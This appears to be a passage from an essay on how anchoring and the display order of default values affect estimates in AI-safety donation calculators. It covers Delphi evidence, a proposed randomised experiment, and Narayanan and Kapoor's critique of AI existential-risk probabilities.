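The evidence on accuracy is fairly good, at least for questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright's 1999 review found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. The two experiments described earlier, with reef experts and adolescents, gave mixed results.

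Recording private estimates also preserves information that might otherwise be lost. The Good Judgment Project, a team in a US government forecasting tournament, ran a prediction market in which traders had to state their own probability before every order. A weighted combination of these probabilities was at least as accurate as the market price. Combining them with the price was more accurate than using the price alone, so traders evidently had information that the price didn't reflect.

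But asking people for an estimate first can make them reluctant to change it. In experiments where people give an estimate, see someone else's and then revise, they typically move only about 30% of the way towards the other figure, even when moving halfway would be more accurate. If the number shown is based on good evidence, some of those people would have given better estimates if they had seen it first.

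### When showing values first is better

Good forecasters usually look for a base rate before they consider what is special about a case. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training, which included looking for comparable cases, improved forecasts of world events by 6 to 11%. A forecaster who starts from a relevant base rate is anchoring on evidence, so withholding it to avoid influencing their first estimate would make that estimate worse.

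A newcomer may also have no estimate of their own for a default to bias. Someone who has never considered how much risk doubling the field would remove might type 50% to mean "no idea", or close the page. Multiplying that 50% by other guesses gives a figure no more meaningful than the default would have given, and probably less.

These arguments are strongest for facts. A calculator can reasonably begin by showing the size of the field, what a researcher costs and how often comparable research programmes succeeded. The arguments are much weaker for T, where the "base rate" is often one commenter's guess. The calculator could still offer newcomers an "I don't know" button that fills in the default and records that the user had no view of their own, so that analysts can avoid counting untouched defaults as opinions.

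Showing several values is better than showing one. A user who sees only the superforecasters' 0.38% will probably estimate a lower risk than a user who sees only the 25% median that leaders of AI safety organisations gave in February 2026. A user who sees both figures, along with who gave them and when, at least learns that people disagree.

### One screen in two orders

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the order could affect a donor using the doubling formula. The calculator uses a field of 1,000 people and a cost of $1 million for each extra person. Its defaults are a 20% risk and a 5% reduction in that risk per doubling. Without seeing those defaults, the donor would estimate a 4% risk and a 1% reduction per doubling.

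In the values-first version, the donor sees 20% and 5%, thinks both are too high and lowers them. With a pull of one half, the donor stops at 12% and 3%.

In the ask-first version, the boxes are empty. The donor enters 4% and 1%, and the software saves them. It then shows the defaults, their sources and the reasons for them. The donor finds one reason convincing, changes the entries to 5% and 2%, and writes a sentence explaining why.

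| Entries | Risk | Removed per doubling | Microdooms per extra person | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 20% | 5% | 14.4 | $6.9 million |
| Values first | 12% | 3% | 5.2 | $19 million |
| Ask first, private | 4% | 1% | 0.58 | $173 million |
| Ask first, revised | 5% | 2% | 1.4 | $69 million |

Each anchor tripled one of the donor's inputs, so together they multiplied the estimated benefit by nine. A chain with four inputs anchored this way could be off by a factor of 81. A donor with a limit of $100 million per basis point would fund the work in both the values-first and ask-first versions. In the ask-first version, however, the donor would fund it only after revising, and anyone could see that the decision depended on the reason for the revision.

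### A test of the difference

No published experiment appears to have randomised this order for AI safety spending. None of the calculators, surveys and panels described earlier did, including the panel that read NunoSempere's opinionated briefing.

The closest experiment tested the effect of arguments instead of numbers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) had 111 AI experts rate their agreement with nine statements, such as that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Each expert then read one of four randomly assigned passages, including a neutral news article, and rated the statements again. A version that showed experts suggested values instead of passages, and asked them for the price of a basis point of risk reduction instead of their agreement, would be half of the experiment that donors need.

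The full experiment would randomly divide people into four groups. Two would see a default before answering, and two would answer first, see a default and then revise. In each pair, one group's default would imply $10 million per basis point and the other's $1 billion. The researchers would then compare the gap between the high-default and low-default groups' final answers in each pair. If those answers differ by a factor of ten when people see the default first, but only by a factor of three when they answer first, then answering first has roughly halved the default's effect, measured in orders of magnitude.

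Such an experiment needs many participants because people's answers vary so much. If they typically vary by a factor of 30 either way, the researchers would need about 1,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. There are too few specialists for this. With 60 of them, about as many as answered Scott Alexander's survey, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 150-fold, which is more than the gap between the two defaults. They could ask each specialist about 20 grants and randomise the order for each grant, although 20 answers from one person provide less information than answers from 20 people.

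That would measure influence but not accuracy, since nobody knows the true price. The researchers could add similar questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as how much funders will give to AI safety or how many graduates of a fellowship will find research jobs. Some of the displayed values should be good estimates and others badly wrong. If users who see the values first do better with the good ones and much worse with the bad ones, the best order depends on how far users can trust the calculator's author. The researchers should also count how many people in each group give up, because if newcomers abandon a careful procedure, the results will reflect only the opinions of enthusiasts.

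### Are the probabilities worth eliciting?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think a better procedure would not solve the main problem. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events or to a reliable theory. Insurers use past car accidents, and astronomers combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics. They argue that extinction from AI has neither a close precedent nor such a theory. They call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and say a government can't use them to justify costly restrictions to people who reasonably disagree.

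They think a forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much, because standard scoring barely detects exaggerated small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, a judge would need around a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing the accurate one score higher, or a trillion with another common scoring rule.

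Far fewer questions are needed if both forecasters answer the same ones, because luck then affects both alike. On the same assumptions, about 100,000 shared questions are enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%. A tournament of that size is feasible. Detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in a million would still take about ten million questions on events rarer than that. Skill at forecasting rare earthquakes also might not carry over to AI.

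Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, and some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for saying 0% if the event then happens. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) agrees that the usual rules work badly for exceptional events. It describes a rule under which a forecaster who raises an earthquake forecast from one in a million to one in ten loses almost a tenth of their usual payment, so overstating the risk steadily reduces their pay. But no rule can penalize anyone after human extinction, so a forecaster who cared only about payment would always put the risk of extinction at zero.

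Anchoring is also part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored until then. Now that the medians are public, Narayanan and Kapoor expect participants in any later tournament to start from those medians and adjust slightly. The forecasts would then agree more closely even if participants had learned nothing new about AI.

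One reply is that people who make decisions about complex topics already rely on implicit forecasts, their own and other people's, as Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Writing these forecasts down at least lets others argue with them. This answers the claim that policymakers can do without forecasts, but not the complaint that the written numbers look more reliable than they are.

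A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that their argument from uncertainty also applies to their own claims. If nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or that it would probably increase the risk. They place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, but someone who thinks the danger is real could reasonably place it on the companies building the technology. Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed reasoning also applies, since someone who confidently gives a very low probability needs good evidence too.

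Another reader strengthened the objection by noting that an estimate of P needs a baseline in which nobody does any more safety work. This baseline is roughly clear for climate change, because companies have little reason to cut emissions without a policy. But AI companies try to make their products controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. Two people could therefore give different values of P because they imagine different amounts of ordinary safety work. Asking how much difference one grant makes avoids some of this confusion, though respondents still have to imagine what companies would do without the grant.

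People who want to use these forecasts can also doubt them. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* is by someone who usually adopts whatever forecasting sites say and would like to do the same for existential risks, but finds none of the combined forecasts reliable. Nobody has good data on whether skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using forecasts in public policy, and accept that they may help private decision makers such as companies. This includes donors, who don't need to convince every reasonable citizen before giving money. The lack of evidence affects donors just as much, but they can check whether it changes their decision. Suppose a grant costs $10 million per basis point if the risk from AI is 3%. At the superforecasters' 0.38% it costs about $79 million, still far below the $4 billion that would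 match a malaria charity. At the public's one in 30 million it costs $9 trillion. The dispute between experts and superforecasters therefore doesn't change the donor's decision, which depends on whether to believe the answers people gave after reading about lightning.
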